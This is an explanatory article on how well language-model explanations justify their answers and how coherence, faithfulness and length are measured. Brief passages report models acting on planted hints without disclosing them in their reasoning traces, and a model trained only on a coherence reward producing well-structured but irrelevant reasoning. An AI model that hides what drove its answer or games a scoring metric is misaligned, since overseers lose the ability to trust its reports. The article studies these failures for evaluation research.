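# Explanations written by language models: scaling, coherence, and the gap between answering and justifying

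## What a generated explanation is and the ways it can fail

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. When asked a question, it usually returns an *answer*, such as a number, label or verdict, and an *explanation*, text that offers a reason why the answer is right. One can be good when the other is bad. For example, a model can reach the right number through faulty arithmetic, or give a fluent, orderly explanation for a wrong one.

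Arithmetic errors in an explanation are harder to catch when the final answer is right. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a classroom, where a teacher can easily filter out worked solutions that end in the wrong answer but has no such easy check for a faulty solution that ends in the right one.

### How a model comes to write explanations

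The unit of prediction is the *token*, a word or a piece of a word. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software picks one token on the strength of those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole text is therefore a product of many small predictions:

p(w₁, …, wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

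In pretraining, the first stage of training, engineers adjust the model until it gives high probability to the tokens that people actually wrote. This teaches the form of an explanation more directly than its truth. Words like "first" and "therefore", and equations that use the previous result, appear in millions of documents on every subject, but whether a given step is true often depends on something outside the document. *Language Models* (2023), an introductory guide, uses the example "The Declaration of Independence was signed by the Second Continental Congress in the year", from which a model can predict "1776". When the preceding words don't give the model enough to go on, it still supplies a fluent next word, which may be false.

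Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) made a version of this argument precise in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They proved that a pretrained model generates false statements at a rate at least roughly twice its error rate at telling valid statements from errors. Models seldom misspell words because spelling follows patterns they can learn, but birthdays follow no pattern. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear there exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday as day and month, telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates, all in the right format.

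The theorem does not depend on models writing one word at a time, which the researchers note is also how people speak. It also does not explain every kind of error. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) found no statistical reason for pretraining to produce falsehoods in systematic matters such as arithmetic. When a model gets a sum wrong, more likely causes are a badly learned rule and mistakes in the training text.

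A *reasoning model* is a language model that engineers have trained further to write a long *reasoning trace* before it answers. The trace, also called a chain of thought, includes trial calculations, checks and abandoned attempts. As *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) explains, one pass through the network allows only a fixed amount of computation, but a model that writes down partial results can read them back and take more steps on a harder problem. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was the first of these models. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a method for training one. During training, DeepSeek's model R1-Zero improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. Its traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so the company trained a second model, R1, partly to fix this.

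The method behind the rise is *outcome-based reinforcement learning*: training that rewards a model for a right final answer and ignores the steps. The model writes several solutions to a problem, a program compares each final answer with the known one, and training makes the successful solutions more probable. The usual reward, in the formulation of *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026), is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. DeepSeek-AI added a reward for putting the trace between the proper tags, but none for what the trace contained. Its algorithm scores each solution against the others in its group:

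advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose that 4 of 16 solutions end in the right answer and all keep to the format. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right solution scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. A solution that reaches the right answer by accident also gets +1.7. *Good Reasoning Makes Good Demonstrations* (2026) points out that this happens most easily when the answer is a simple value that a model can guess. The alternative is process-based feedback, which evaluates each step.

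### Traces, later explanations and proofs

People use "explanation" loosely for three different products, and evidence about one does not carry over to the others. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, formalizes the order of generation. Let x be the question and y the answer. With a reasoning trace r, the model first draws r from p(r | x) and then y from p(y | x, r), so the trace can influence the answer. With an explanation z that follows the answer, the model draws y from p(y | x) and then z from p(z | x, y), so the explanation cannot have influenced the answer. The model generates a likely justification whether or not the answer is right.

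A reasoning model typically writes a long trace, an answer and then a short account for the user. Readers can easily mistake the short account for the trace. In *Position*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) stress that the two are different, and note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not show users the raw traces of their production models. DeepSeek's R1 does show its full trace, which often runs to several pages for a simple problem.

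A proof or a report is text for a reader who wants to check a result, and it is often all that the model was supposed to deliver. If the task is "prove that", there is no separate number to compare with a key, so somebody has to read the argument or put it into a form that a computer can check. A proof is also different from a record of how the model found it. In May 2026, an OpenAI reasoning model solved the unit distance problem, a famous question about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, the chain of thought that the company released was a "rewritten summary" that two human experts had made with another OpenAI model. Readers can learn something from that summary about the route to the proof, but they are not reading the text that the model wrote while working on it.

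### One price, six explanations

A shop prices a coat at 80 pounds, cuts the price by 25%, and then takes a further 10% off the reduced price. What does the coat cost? The right answer is 54 pounds.

| Version | Explanation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Sound | The first cut takes 25% of 80, which is 20, and leaves 60. The second takes 10% of 60, which is 6, and leaves 54. | 54 |
| (b) Coherent but wrong | Cuts of 25% and 10% make 35% in all. 35% of 80 is 28, and 80 less 28 is 52. | 52 |
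| (c) Right answer, false step | 25% of 80 is 20 and 10% of 80 is 6. 80 less 26 is 54. | 54 |
| (d) Key step missing | The first cut brings the price down to 60. So the coat costs 54. | 54 |
| (e) Out of order | 60 less 6 is 54. The second cut is 10% of 60, which is 6. The first cut takes 20 from 80 and leaves 60. | 54 |
| (f) Sound text, copied answer | Word for word the same as (a), but a note beside the question gave the answer as 54 and the model took it from there. | 54 |

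All six have *fluency*, meaning grammatical and natural wording, whatever the content. *Coherence* requires the parts to fit together in order and lead to the stated answer, though the premises may still be false. The 35% explanation is coherent because each sentence uses the one before it and the last one gives 52. It lacks *validity*, which requires each step to follow from the question and the earlier steps. The second cut applies to 60 pounds, not 80, so the two cuts do not add up to 35%.

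The version with the false step is invalid too, since 10% of 80 is 8. The 6 comes from a different calculation and happens to make the answer right. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) uses the label "lucky guess" for a right answer with wrong or irrelevant reasoning. Current models still produce these. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) describe a physics question that asked how many of a system's characteristic values lie below 14. The model wrongly inferred that every non-zero value occurs exactly twice. It mistook two different values, about 11.79 and 11.85, for one repeated value, but its count was still correct because both are below 14.

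*Completeness* means that the explanation includes every step the conclusion needs. The jump from 60 to 54 is correct, but it skips a step that a reader who already knows how to do the sum will fill in without noticing. The terms are not standard. In their survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, Lee and Hockenmaier (2025) treat a missing step as a failure of coherence, because the next step relies on something the text has not supplied. They add that the judgement is subjective, since one team of annotators marked a kind of trivial step as necessary and another team marked the same kind as unnecessary.

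Putting an explanation's steps out of order makes it incoherent, even if every statement remains true. An *LLM judge*, a language model that grades another model's output, may accept such an explanation. In an example from *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026), the judge solved the problem itself, found that the final answer matched, and did not penalise the scrambled steps.

Coherence can also fail in the last line. In *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient*, Chu, Damm and colleagues (2026) asked the small open model Qwen3-8B which of two films has the director who was born first. The model correctly stated that the director of *Moonstruck* was born in 1926 and the director of *Please Give* in 1960, concluded that the director of *Moonstruck* was born first, and then answered *Please Give*. Among 2,598 responses from three small and medium-sized open models, human annotators found 145 in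 which every step was supported but the text did not establish the model's answer. In 69 of these, the text established the right answer but the model submitted a different one.

*Plausibility* is how convincing a reader finds an explanation, so it depends on the reader as well as the text. *ZARA* (Chen, Yen and colleagues, 2023) counts an explanation as plausible if it gives reasonable support to the model's answer, even when that answer is wrong. In its example, the correct answer to a multiple-choice question was "bed", but the model chose "couch" and explained that a couch is made for people to relax on. In the same experiments, which used models far smaller than today's, plausible explanations accompanied right answers much more often than implausible ones did. Plausibility is therefore some evidence that an answer is correct, but it is never conclusive.

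*Faithfulness* means that the explanation reports what led the model to its answer. The copied answer fails only in this respect, and rereading cannot reveal the failure because the text is identical to that of the sound one. Testing for faithfulness requires an intervention. Nwadike and colleagues suggest changing a step that ought to matter and seeing whether the answer changes with it. Another approach is to plant a hint, and *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) cites several experiments in which models acted on a hint without mentioning it in their reasoning traces. A faithful explanation can still describe a bad method, as when a model really did add 25 and 10 and said so.

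*Legibility* is how easily a given reader, human or model, can follow and use the text. The valid calculation "80 × 0.75 × 0.9 = 54" is clear enough to an accountant but little help to a child who has just started learning percentages. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) measured how often weaker models could finish a problem when given the opening portions of a reasoning trace. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the twelve open models tested but ranked eleventh on this measure, though Kimi-K2-Thinking, third in accuracy, ranked first. Text can also be easy to follow without showing how the model reached its answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) found that the text of a correct response gives hardly any indication of which steps influenced the answer.

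### The answer-justification gap

*Final-answer accuracy* is the share of questions a model answers correctly, regardless of its explanation. The *answer-justification gap* is the share of questions it answers correctly without giving an explanation that establishes the answer.

| Question | Explanation | Answer right? | Right and established? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sound | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Sound | Yes | Yes |
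| 3 | Sound | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | Sound, answer copied from a hint | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | All steps there, out of order | Yes | Yes |
| 6 | False step | Yes | No |
| 7 | Key step missing | Yes | No |
| 8 | Argument leads to a different answer | Yes | No |
| 9 | Coherent, false first step | No | No |
| 10 | Slip in the last line | No | No |

Accuracy is 80%, but only 50% of the questions have both a correct answer and an explanation that establishes it, so the gap is 30 percentage points. Question 4 does not widen the gap, which depends on whether the text establishes the answer and not on whether it is faithful. A grader who rejects scrambled arguments would also fail the explanation for question 5, making the gap 40 points.

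Real measurements are just as sensitive to what counts as a failure. Yeadon and colleagues collected 237 solutions to hard physics questions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. 130 had a right answer and no error, 24 had a right answer with an error somewhere in the steps, and 83 had a wrong answer. So 65.0% of the solutions had a right answer and 54.9% had a right answer with no error, a gap of 10.1 points. But in 22 of the 24, the model later repaired the error, or the error concerned a side claim or did not affect the result. Only 2 lacked a valid argument for the answer, and counting only those as failures shrinks the gap to 0.8 points. The annotators did not treat an omitted proof as an error, so some of the 130 solutions without errors may have incomplete explanations.

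On Chu and colleagues' film-type questions, accuracy was 81.4% and 73.7% of responses had fully reliable traces. This 7.7-point gap is for easier material but weaker models. Older figures can be much larger. Lee and Hockenmaier cite a 51.8% rate of invalid traces behind right answers on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems, for models from 2024 or earlier.

The unit distance proof shows that the best language models can sustain a long, coherent argument. This was once reasonable to doubt, and as late as 2025 a team at Apple described the reasoning of such models as an "illusion" that collapsed on harder puzzles. A given explanation may still fail to establish its answer, to report how the model reached it, or to be clear enough for its reader to follow. Coherence is a poor guide to whether an explanation establishes its answer. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), adding an irrelevant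 passage to graduate economics questions lowered the accuracy of 38 models from 62.2% to 49.1%, while their explanations stayed as coherent as before.

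## How coherence is scored

Reading explanations one by one is slow, so researchers often use a program to score their coherence. The program takes in the explanation, sometimes with the question or the right answer, and returns a number. Depending on the program, the number may reflect shared subject matter, an absence of contradictions, the types of sentence in the argument, or a language model's rating of the whole text.

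### Similarity between neighbouring steps

The simplest method splits an explanation into steps and turns each step into an *embedding*, a list of numbers from a neural network that gives similar lists to sentences with similar meanings. If u and v are the embeddings of two neighbouring steps, their cosine similarity is

cos(u, v) = (u · v) ÷ (|u| × |v|)

The similarity is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and near 0 when they have little in common. The coherence score is the average similarity over all neighbouring pairs.

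*OncoReason* (Hemadri, Guruju and colleagues, 2025) used embedding similarity to score the coherence of reasoning traces about 24,950 cancer patients, generated with models such as DeepSeek-R1. Coherence averaged 0.463 and ranged from 0.179 to 0.812. The researchers took these scores, together with those for relevance and repetition, as evidence that the reasoning was logically continuous. But two sentences about the same tumour get similar embeddings whether or not one follows from the other.

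Simple arithmetic on the coat example shows the problem. A cruder list can replace the embedding, with a 1 for every word or number in the sentence and a 0 for everything else. The two sentences of the sound explanation contain 13 and 12 different words and numbers and share 8 of them, so their similarity is 8 ÷ √(13 × 12), or 0.64. The 35% mistake can be written in the same form: "The first cut takes 25% of 80, which is 20, and leaves 60. The second takes 10% of 80, which is 8, and leaves 52." These sentences also have a similarity of 0.64. In its original wording, the same mistake scores only 0.35, because the sentences happen to share fewer words.

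| Explanation | Answer | Word similarity | Contradictions between neighbours | Contradiction-based score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 54 | 0.64 | 0 | 1 |
| 35% mistake in the form of the sound explanation | 52 | 0.64 | 0 | 1 |
| 35% mistake in its original wording | 52 | 0.35 | 0 | 1 |

Real embeddings handle synonyms much better, but the first two explanations differ in only three numbers. Cosine similarity also doesn't depend on the order of the two steps being compared. Reversing the whole explanation keeps the same neighbouring pairs, so its score doesn't change.

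### Entailment and contradiction

The last two columns of the table come from a different kind of check. An *entailment model* reads two sentences and decides whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. Şenol, Agrawal and Liu (2026), in *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs*, ran such a model on each pair of neighbouring sentences. For an explanation of n sentences, the score is

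local coherence = 1 − (contradictory neighbouring pairs) ÷ (n − 1)

A one-sentence response automatically scores 1. All three coat explanations also score 1 if the entailment model makes no mistakes. The 35% explanation contradicts the question, but this doesn't lower its score because the check compares only the explanation's sentences with one another.

An entailment model can also label consistent statements as contradictory. "Leaves 60" and "leaves 54" describe the price at two different moments, but a model could label them a contradiction and give the sound explanation a 0. Such errors may help explain why Phi-2, a small older model from Microsoft, scored higher for local coherence than DeepSeek-V3 (0.762 versus 0.680) on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, even though Phi-2 answered 24.0% correctly and DeepSeek-V3 answered 90.4%.

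Phi-2 had the highest overall coherence of the seven models, at 0.860, and the lowest accuracy, at 42.6%. Across the 28 combinations of model and question set, the correlation between coherence and accuracy was −0.083. With so few data points, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.435 to 0.291, so a moderate relationship in either direction remains possible. Şenol and colleagues say that a high coherence score means only that the program found no local contradiction.

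Checking neighbours alone misses a clash between the first sentence and the fifth, and ignores whether the text supports its conclusion. *Explainable Automated Fact-Checking for Public Health Claims* (Kotonya and Toni, 2020) therefore separates global coherence, which relates each sentence to the claim under examination, from local coherence, which relates the sentences to one another. If E is the explanation and C the claim, the definitions are:

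- *Strong global coherence:* every sentence in E entails C.
- *Weak global coherence:* no sentence in E entails the negation of C.
- *Local coherence:* no sentence in E contradicts another.

The strong condition makes sense for a fact-check in which each sentence is a separate piece of evidence, but it makes little sense for a calculation. "The first cut leaves 60" does not by itself entail that the coat costs 54 pounds, so the sound explanation fails the condition. The weak condition is too easy to meet, since even an irrelevant remark about the weather would not contradict the coat's price.

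*RU22Fact* (2024), which deals with claims about the war between Russia and Ukraine, reports that entailment models approximate weak global coherence and local coherence reliably but do poorly on strong global coherence.

The choice of entailment model can greatly change a coherence score, and can also change which writing model scores higher. *Tell Me Why* (2024) used four entailment models to score explanations of public health claims. For the same explanations by Vicuna-13B, an open model, local coherence ranged from 6.74 to 43.51 out of 100. When the writing models had to give a verdict as well as an explanation, Llama-70B scored higher than Vicuna-13B with two of the entailment models and lower with the other two.

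### ROSCOE and ReCEval

By 2022, researchers were combining these checks into suites. *ROSCOE* (2022) has four groups of scores. One uses embeddings to match steps to the question, another looks for similarity and repetition, a third looks for contradictions, and the last measures how natural the language is. Its check for internal contradiction covers every pair of steps:

self-consistency = 1 − (highest probability of contradiction in any pair)

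Using the worst pair instead of the average matters in long texts. One flat contradiction among the 29 neighbouring pairs of a 30-step trace lowers an average by about 3%, but it lowers the *ROSCOE* score almost to zero. The drawback is that wrongly flagging one pair as a contradiction also lowers the score almost to zero.

Matching steps to the question can reward the 35% mistake instead of catching it. The question includes 80 and 10% but not 60, so the incorrect step "10% of 80" resembles it more than the correct step "10% of 60" does.

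ReCEval, from 2023, asks two things of each step: whether it is correct, given its own premises and the earlier steps, and whether it is informative. A step is informative if it makes the model's answer easier to predict:

information gain of step i = log p(answer | steps 1 to i) − log p(answer | steps 1 to i − 1)

This detects padding, which a search for contradictions cannot. But the formula uses the answer that the model gave, so the false step "Cuts of 25% and 10% make 35% in all" counts as highly informative about the model's answer, 52. Only the separate correctness check can reject the step, and that check relies on an entailment model handling successive discounts correctly.

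### The types of sentence in an argument

Kim and Yang (2026), in *TRACE*, take a different approach and look at the role each sentence plays. They borrow six roles from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's account of argument: claim, evidence, warrant (the link from evidence to claim), backing for the warrant, qualifier and rebuttal. They add two from the psychology of how people monitor their own thinking: monitoring, as in "wait, I need to be more careful", and evaluation. A small classifier gives each sentence one or more of these labels, or none. The score is

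TRACE = 0.7 × state validity + 0.3 × transition coherence

State validity measures how closely each sentence's labels match a list of approved combinations. A plain claim gets 1, and a claim with a qualifier such as "I think" gets 0.5. Transition coherence depends on which labels follow which:

transition coherence = ½ × [(good transitions − bad transitions) ÷ all transitions + 1]

A move from evidence to a claim counts as good, while a move from one qualifier to another, or between qualifiers and monitoring in either direction, counts as bad. If the first sentence of each explanation in the coat example is labeled as evidence and the second as a claim, both sentences are approved and the one transition is good, so the sound explanation and the wrong one both get a perfect 1.

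Despite this, TRACE correlated with accuracy at 0.74 across seven models and 39 benchmarks, while trace length correlated at −0.147. Kim and Yang also found that TRACE correlated with accuracy at 0.78 or higher within each model.

These figures are partly a result of fitting, because Kim and Yang tried every possible list of good and bad transitions and kept the one that correlated best with benchmark accuracy. The correlation is also between averages for whole benchmarks. Models hesitate more and make more mistakes on hard questions, which would produce a correlation even if TRACE scores were no different for right and wrong answers to the same question. The average difference in TRACE between individual right and wrong answers was only 0.038 to 0.071, depending on the subject. On AIME competition problems, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same TRACE score (0.581 and 0.582)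 but accuracies of 92% and 32%.

The classifier also adds some noise. It did worst on warrants, the sentences that connect the evidence to the conclusion. Measured against human labels, its F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) for warrants was 0.547 out of 1.

### Judges with a rubric

An LLM judge can read the whole explanation and, in principle, notice that a discount was applied to the wrong price. The tester writes a rubric that describes what each mark means, and the judge assigns the marks. In *Filtered Reasoning Score*, Pathak, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini the question, the full response, the right answer and a rubric with four headings. *Coherence* meant that the explanation progressed smoothly from step to step. *Utility* meant that the steps contributed to the solution and the calculations were correct. *Factuality* meant that the explanation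 was accurate and grounded in the problem. *Faithfulness* meant that it was internally consistent and made no unjustified leaps, not that it truly reported what led the model to its answer.

Each mark runs from 1 to 5, and the reasoning score is the average of the four after rescaling:

reasoning score = ¼ × Σ (mark − 1) ÷ 4

Marks of 2, 2, 2 and 5 therefore give 0.44.

Many systems generate several responses and keep the one in which the model is most confident, so Pathak and colleagues focused on confident reasoning traces. They sampled 16 traces per question and ranked them by the average probability of each trace's least likely tokens. The Filtered Reasoning Score is the average reasoning score, out of 100, of the top 10% of traces.

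The nine open models tested had between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters, all small by the standards of late 2026. Two of them each solved 63.6% of a set of competition maths problems but differed by 16.5 points on the new score. Qwen2.5-7B ranked first in accuracy across six benchmarks but seventh on the new score. Phi-4-Reasoning averaged 81.5 over the more confident half of its traces but 69.7 over the most confident tenth. Many of its most confident traces reached the right answer and then repeated text at length, and repetition is easy for a model to predict.

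The judge's four marks probably did not measure four separate qualities. Across the 54 combinations of model and benchmark, faithfulness, coherence and utility correlated with one another at 0.90 to 0.98. Factuality correlated with those three at only 0.35 to 0.61. Ranking the models by faithfulness alone gave almost the same order as using all four marks, with a correlation of 0.994.

The rubric has the judge take off marks for unjustified leaps under faithfulness, for missing connecting logic under coherence, and for steps that do not advance the solution under utility, so one bad passage can easily lower all three scores. The factuality score sometimes differed from the others. For some of the repetitive Phi-4-Reasoning traces, the judge gave 5 for factuality and 2 for everything else.

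These correlations cannot prove that the judge had only one general impression of the reasoning, because they compare averages, and a better model may write text that is better in all three respects. A more direct test would damage one property at a time. Scrambling the sentences of the sound coat explanation should lower the coherence mark but not factuality, while changing "10% of 60" to "10% of 80" should lower utility and factuality but not coherence. The judge in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* let scrambled steps pass, so other judges may fail this test too. Until a judge passes such a test, its coherence mark is best read as a mark for the reasoning in general, and it may be too high for a polished proof.

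### Agreement with human ratings

Pathak and colleagues had ten people mark 500 responses with the same rubric, without seeing the judge's marks. The judge came within one point of the human mark 78% of the time, and the rank correlation was 0.73. Two raters choosing marks at random would be within one point of each other 52% of the time, so the 78% is less impressive than it looks. The correlation is respectable, but it pools all four headings, so it does not show how well the judge and people agreed about coherence. Only one person marked each response, so the study cannot show how well people agree with each other.

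Other comparisons are much less favourable. Nandi, Saxena and Chakraborty (2026), in *Markovian ODE-guided scoring can assess the quality of offline reasoning traces*, compared several automatic scores with human judgements on four sets of reasoning traces. They measured agreement with Somers' D, which is the share of pairs that the automatic score put in the right order minus the share it put in the wrong order, counting only pairs that people rated differently. A score that orders every pair correctly gets 1, and one that does no better than chance gets 0.

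| Score | EntailmentBank | ProofWriter | GSM8K | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROSCOE, average | −0.01 | 0.21 | −0.03 | 0.09 |
| ReCEval | −0.02 | −0.02 | 0.05 | 0.26 |
| Local and global coherence | 0.03 | −0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| LLM judge | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| MarODE | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.23 |

Most of the older scores are barely better than chance. MarODE, the researchers' own method, does best on three of the four datasets, but even a score of 0.34 means that it ordered only about two in three pairs correctly, assuming no ties. Its coherence component models a walk that tends to move between similar steps, and measures how often the walk goes to an adjacent step. On EntailmentBank, this component scored only 0.03 alone, while a component that compared the steps with the supplied evidence scored 0.17. On GSM8K, the coherence component accounted for nearly all of MarODE's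 performance.

Nandi and colleagues also damaged traces by increasing amounts and checked whether the scores fell. The traces came from five models and concerned 8,600 political and other factual claims. Across the models, the association between damage and score ranged from 0.06 to 0.10 for the average *ROSCOE* score, 0.03 to 0.04 for the LLM judge, and 0.24 to 0.29 for MarODE. The researchers designed both the damage and MarODE, so an independent test would be useful.

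One LLM judge's scores correlate with human ratings at 0.73, while another's barely correlate at all, but the studies used different judges, texts and statistics. GPT-4o-mini, the judge with the higher correlation, was also given the correct answer, and it scored explanations from models ranging from Gemma-7B, with a Filtered Reasoning Score of 26.3, to a DeepSeek model with 88.5. Agreeing about quality is easier when some of the explanations are very poor, so agreement measured on one collection of explanations does not reliably predict agreement on another.

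Entailment-based scores also agree only modestly with human judgments. *Tell Me Why* found consistently weak correlations between its automatic measures and human evaluation, and Şenol and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the correlation never exceeded 0.453.

Training a scoring model directly on human judgments seems to help. In *Self-Rationalization in the Wild*, Yang, Glockner and colleagues (2025) collected human ratings of explanations from 13 models, for tasks such as fact-checking and spotting false statements in summaries. An "Acceptability" score, produced by a model trained to predict whether people would accept an explanation, agreed with the ratings better than three general-purpose LLM graders did. However, such a score predicts whether an explanation is plausible to people rather than whether it is valid.

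### Detectors that read the answer instead of the reasoning

A program can also appear to evaluate reasoning when it is only checking the last line. In *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection*, Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues (2026) examined detectors, which are programs that try to spot wrong responses from several sampled reasoning traces. They changed the traces in two ways that leave the reasoning intact. FORCE replaces every final answer with the right one, and REMOVE deletes the lines that announce the answer. Applied to the 35% explanation, FORCE would keep the false sum and put "54" at the end, and a detector that evaluates the reasoning should still flag the explanation.

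Many detectors did not. The researchers measured performance as AUC, the probability that a detector rates a random wrong response as more suspicious than a random right one, so 50% is no better than guessing. One detector, RACE, combines coherence within a trace with agreement between traces and answers. On responses from Gemma-3-27B to a puzzle about tracking swapped objects, it scored 76% under FORCE and 55% under REMOVE. On graduate-level science questions, it scored 24% under FORCE and 59% under REMOVE, so under FORCE it usually rated right responses as more suspicious than wrong ones. Another detector, which checks for disagreement in meaning between samples, fell to exactly 50% on competition maths when FORCE made all the answers identical.

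Zollicoffer and colleagues then built a detector, TRACT, from surface features. It counts question marks and words per step, tracks whether hedging words become more common, and checks whether separate attempts at a question end up using the same vocabulary. On the science questions with Gemma-3-27B, it scored 74% in both tests. The match is expected, because TRACT discards the answer lines before it starts. The score itself is evidence that wrong traces often wander, hedge and disagree with one another, and that simple counts can detect this. But the counts are not reliable everywhere. On the object-tracking puzzle, TRACT scored 84% with one model and 45%, worse than guessing, with another.

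TRACT does not check any step. It counts questions, hedges and disagreement, and there are none to count if a model makes the 35% mistake every time and without hesitation. The researchers therefore describe FORCE and REMOVE as necessary tests that a detector can pass without verifying any logic.

### What a coherence score can support

Coherence scores are most useful for comparing explanations of similar length that answer the same kind of question and are scored by the same program. A sudden drop can point to a contradiction or a trace that has begun to repeat itself. A score can also help people choose between ways of using a model. Pathak and colleagues found that the Filtered Reasoning Score predicted, with a correlation of 0.49, how much reasoning quality improved when a system picked its most confident trace instead of a random one, while accuracy did not predict this improvement.

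Some evidence suggests that rewarding good structure can also improve answers. Kim and Yang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school maths problems. Rewards for right answers and length raised its accuracy from 74.75% to 77.86%, and adding TRACE to the reward raised it to 84.69%.

When the same experiments rewarded only coherence, as measured by TRACE, the model's reasoning shrank to a single claim and a little evidence. When they rewarded coherence and length but not right answers, the model produced well-structured reasoning that was factually irrelevant to the problem. A high coherence score is therefore not evidence that the premises are true, the steps are valid or the answer is right. It also cannot show how the model reached the answer or how easily a particular reader could follow the text.

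## How length is counted and what it says about correctness

Length is even easier to compute than a coherence score, because a program can count words without comparing them. It is harder to interpret, since some researchers take a long reasoning trace as a sign of careful work and others as a sign that the reasoning went wrong.

### Units of length

Length is usually counted in tokens, words, characters or steps. Token counts track the cost of running a model, but different models split the same text into different tokens. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (Feng, Kempe and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares ten models by counting characters.

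Steps are closer to the structure of an argument, but researchers disagree about where one step ends. Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, start a new step at each paragraph break and before words such as "so" and "wait", then merge any piece shorter than 12 words into the one before it. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *The Shape of Overthinking*, count every non-empty line as a step. Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningFlow*, split a single sentence if one half contains a calculation and the other introduces a check.

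Another measure is the share of steps that belong to abandoned attempts. Because it is a proportion, it doesn't automatically rise when a model writes more.

Three explanations of the coat's price show how these measures can disagree. The first is the sound explanation in prose. The second is a series of equations with no spaces inside them: "80×0.25=20. 80−20=60. 60×0.1=6. 60−6=54. 80×0.75×0.9=54." The third makes an error and corrects it: "Cuts of 25% and 10% make 35% in all. Wait, the second cut applies to the reduced price. 80 less 20 is 60, and 60 less 6 is 54." For simplicity, a word in the table is anything between spaces, a step is a sentence, and a token is a word, a run of digits or a symbol.

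| Explanation | Words | Tokens | Steps | Abandoned steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prose | 25 | 33 | 2 | 0% |
| Equations | 5 | 40 | 5 | 0% |
| False start | 29 | 37 | 3 | 33% |

The equations are the shortest explanation in words and the longest in tokens and steps.

It also matters whether a researcher measures the reasoning trace or the explanation written for the user. The AIME traces that Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi collected from Qwen3-8B averaged about 9,000 words, far longer than the usual explanation. Most research on length and correctness measures the trace, so it can't show whether a longer explanation is more likely to be right, or whether readers trust it more.

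### The error-accumulation argument

The best-known reason to distrust long reasoning is that every step is another chance to go wrong. If each step fails with probability e, the probability that all n steps are right is

P(all steps right) = (1 − e)ⁿ

*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) states the assumptions that steps fail independently and with the same probability, and that the final answer is right if and only if every step is right.

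Even a small error rate then becomes serious over many steps. At e = 0.01 per step, the probability of success falls below one half at 69 steps. But if the model repairs nine in ten errors before going on, only one step in a thousand leaves an error behind, and the probability of success at 100 steps rises from 0.37 to 0.90.

| Steps | 1% error rate, no repair | 1% error rate, nine errors in ten repaired |
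|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 50 | 0.61 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 0.37 |

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to find the number of steps H that a model can complete with success rate s, if p = 1 − e is its accuracy on each step:

H = ln(s) ÷ ln(p)

Raising the per-step accuracy p from 0.99 to 0.999 extends H, the number of steps a model can complete with a success rate of one half, from 69 to 693. A barely noticeable improvement in single-step accuracy can therefore make a model reliable over a much greater length, even though compounding errors make long reasoning look hopeless.

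### Testing the assumptions

It was more reasonable to assume that early models did not correct their own mistakes. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on multiplication, logic puzzles and a problem about choosing numbers from a list. Accuracy fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero as the problems grew. GPT-4 got only 59% of three-digit multiplications right.

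Their theory does allow for some recovery. Let sₙ be the probability that the working is correct after n steps, and c the probability that a step puts a wrong result right. The working is correct after a step if it was correct before and the step succeeded, or if it was wrong and the step repaired it:

sₙ = (1 − e) × sₙ₋₁ + c × (1 − sₙ₋₁)

In the long run, the probability of being correct settles at c ÷ (c + e). Dziri and colleagues took c to be the chance of hitting the right result by accident, which is tiny for a task like multiplication, so the probability still falls almost to zero. A model that looks for its own mistakes can have a much larger c. With e = 0.01 and c = 0.09, the probability levels off at 0.90.

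*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) adds a third state, in which the work contains an error that has not yet ruined it. If an error has a 5% chance of becoming fatal and a 45% chance of being repaired at each step, the agent repairs 90% of errors before they become fatal. Long-run success in this three-state model depends mainly on the recovery rate.

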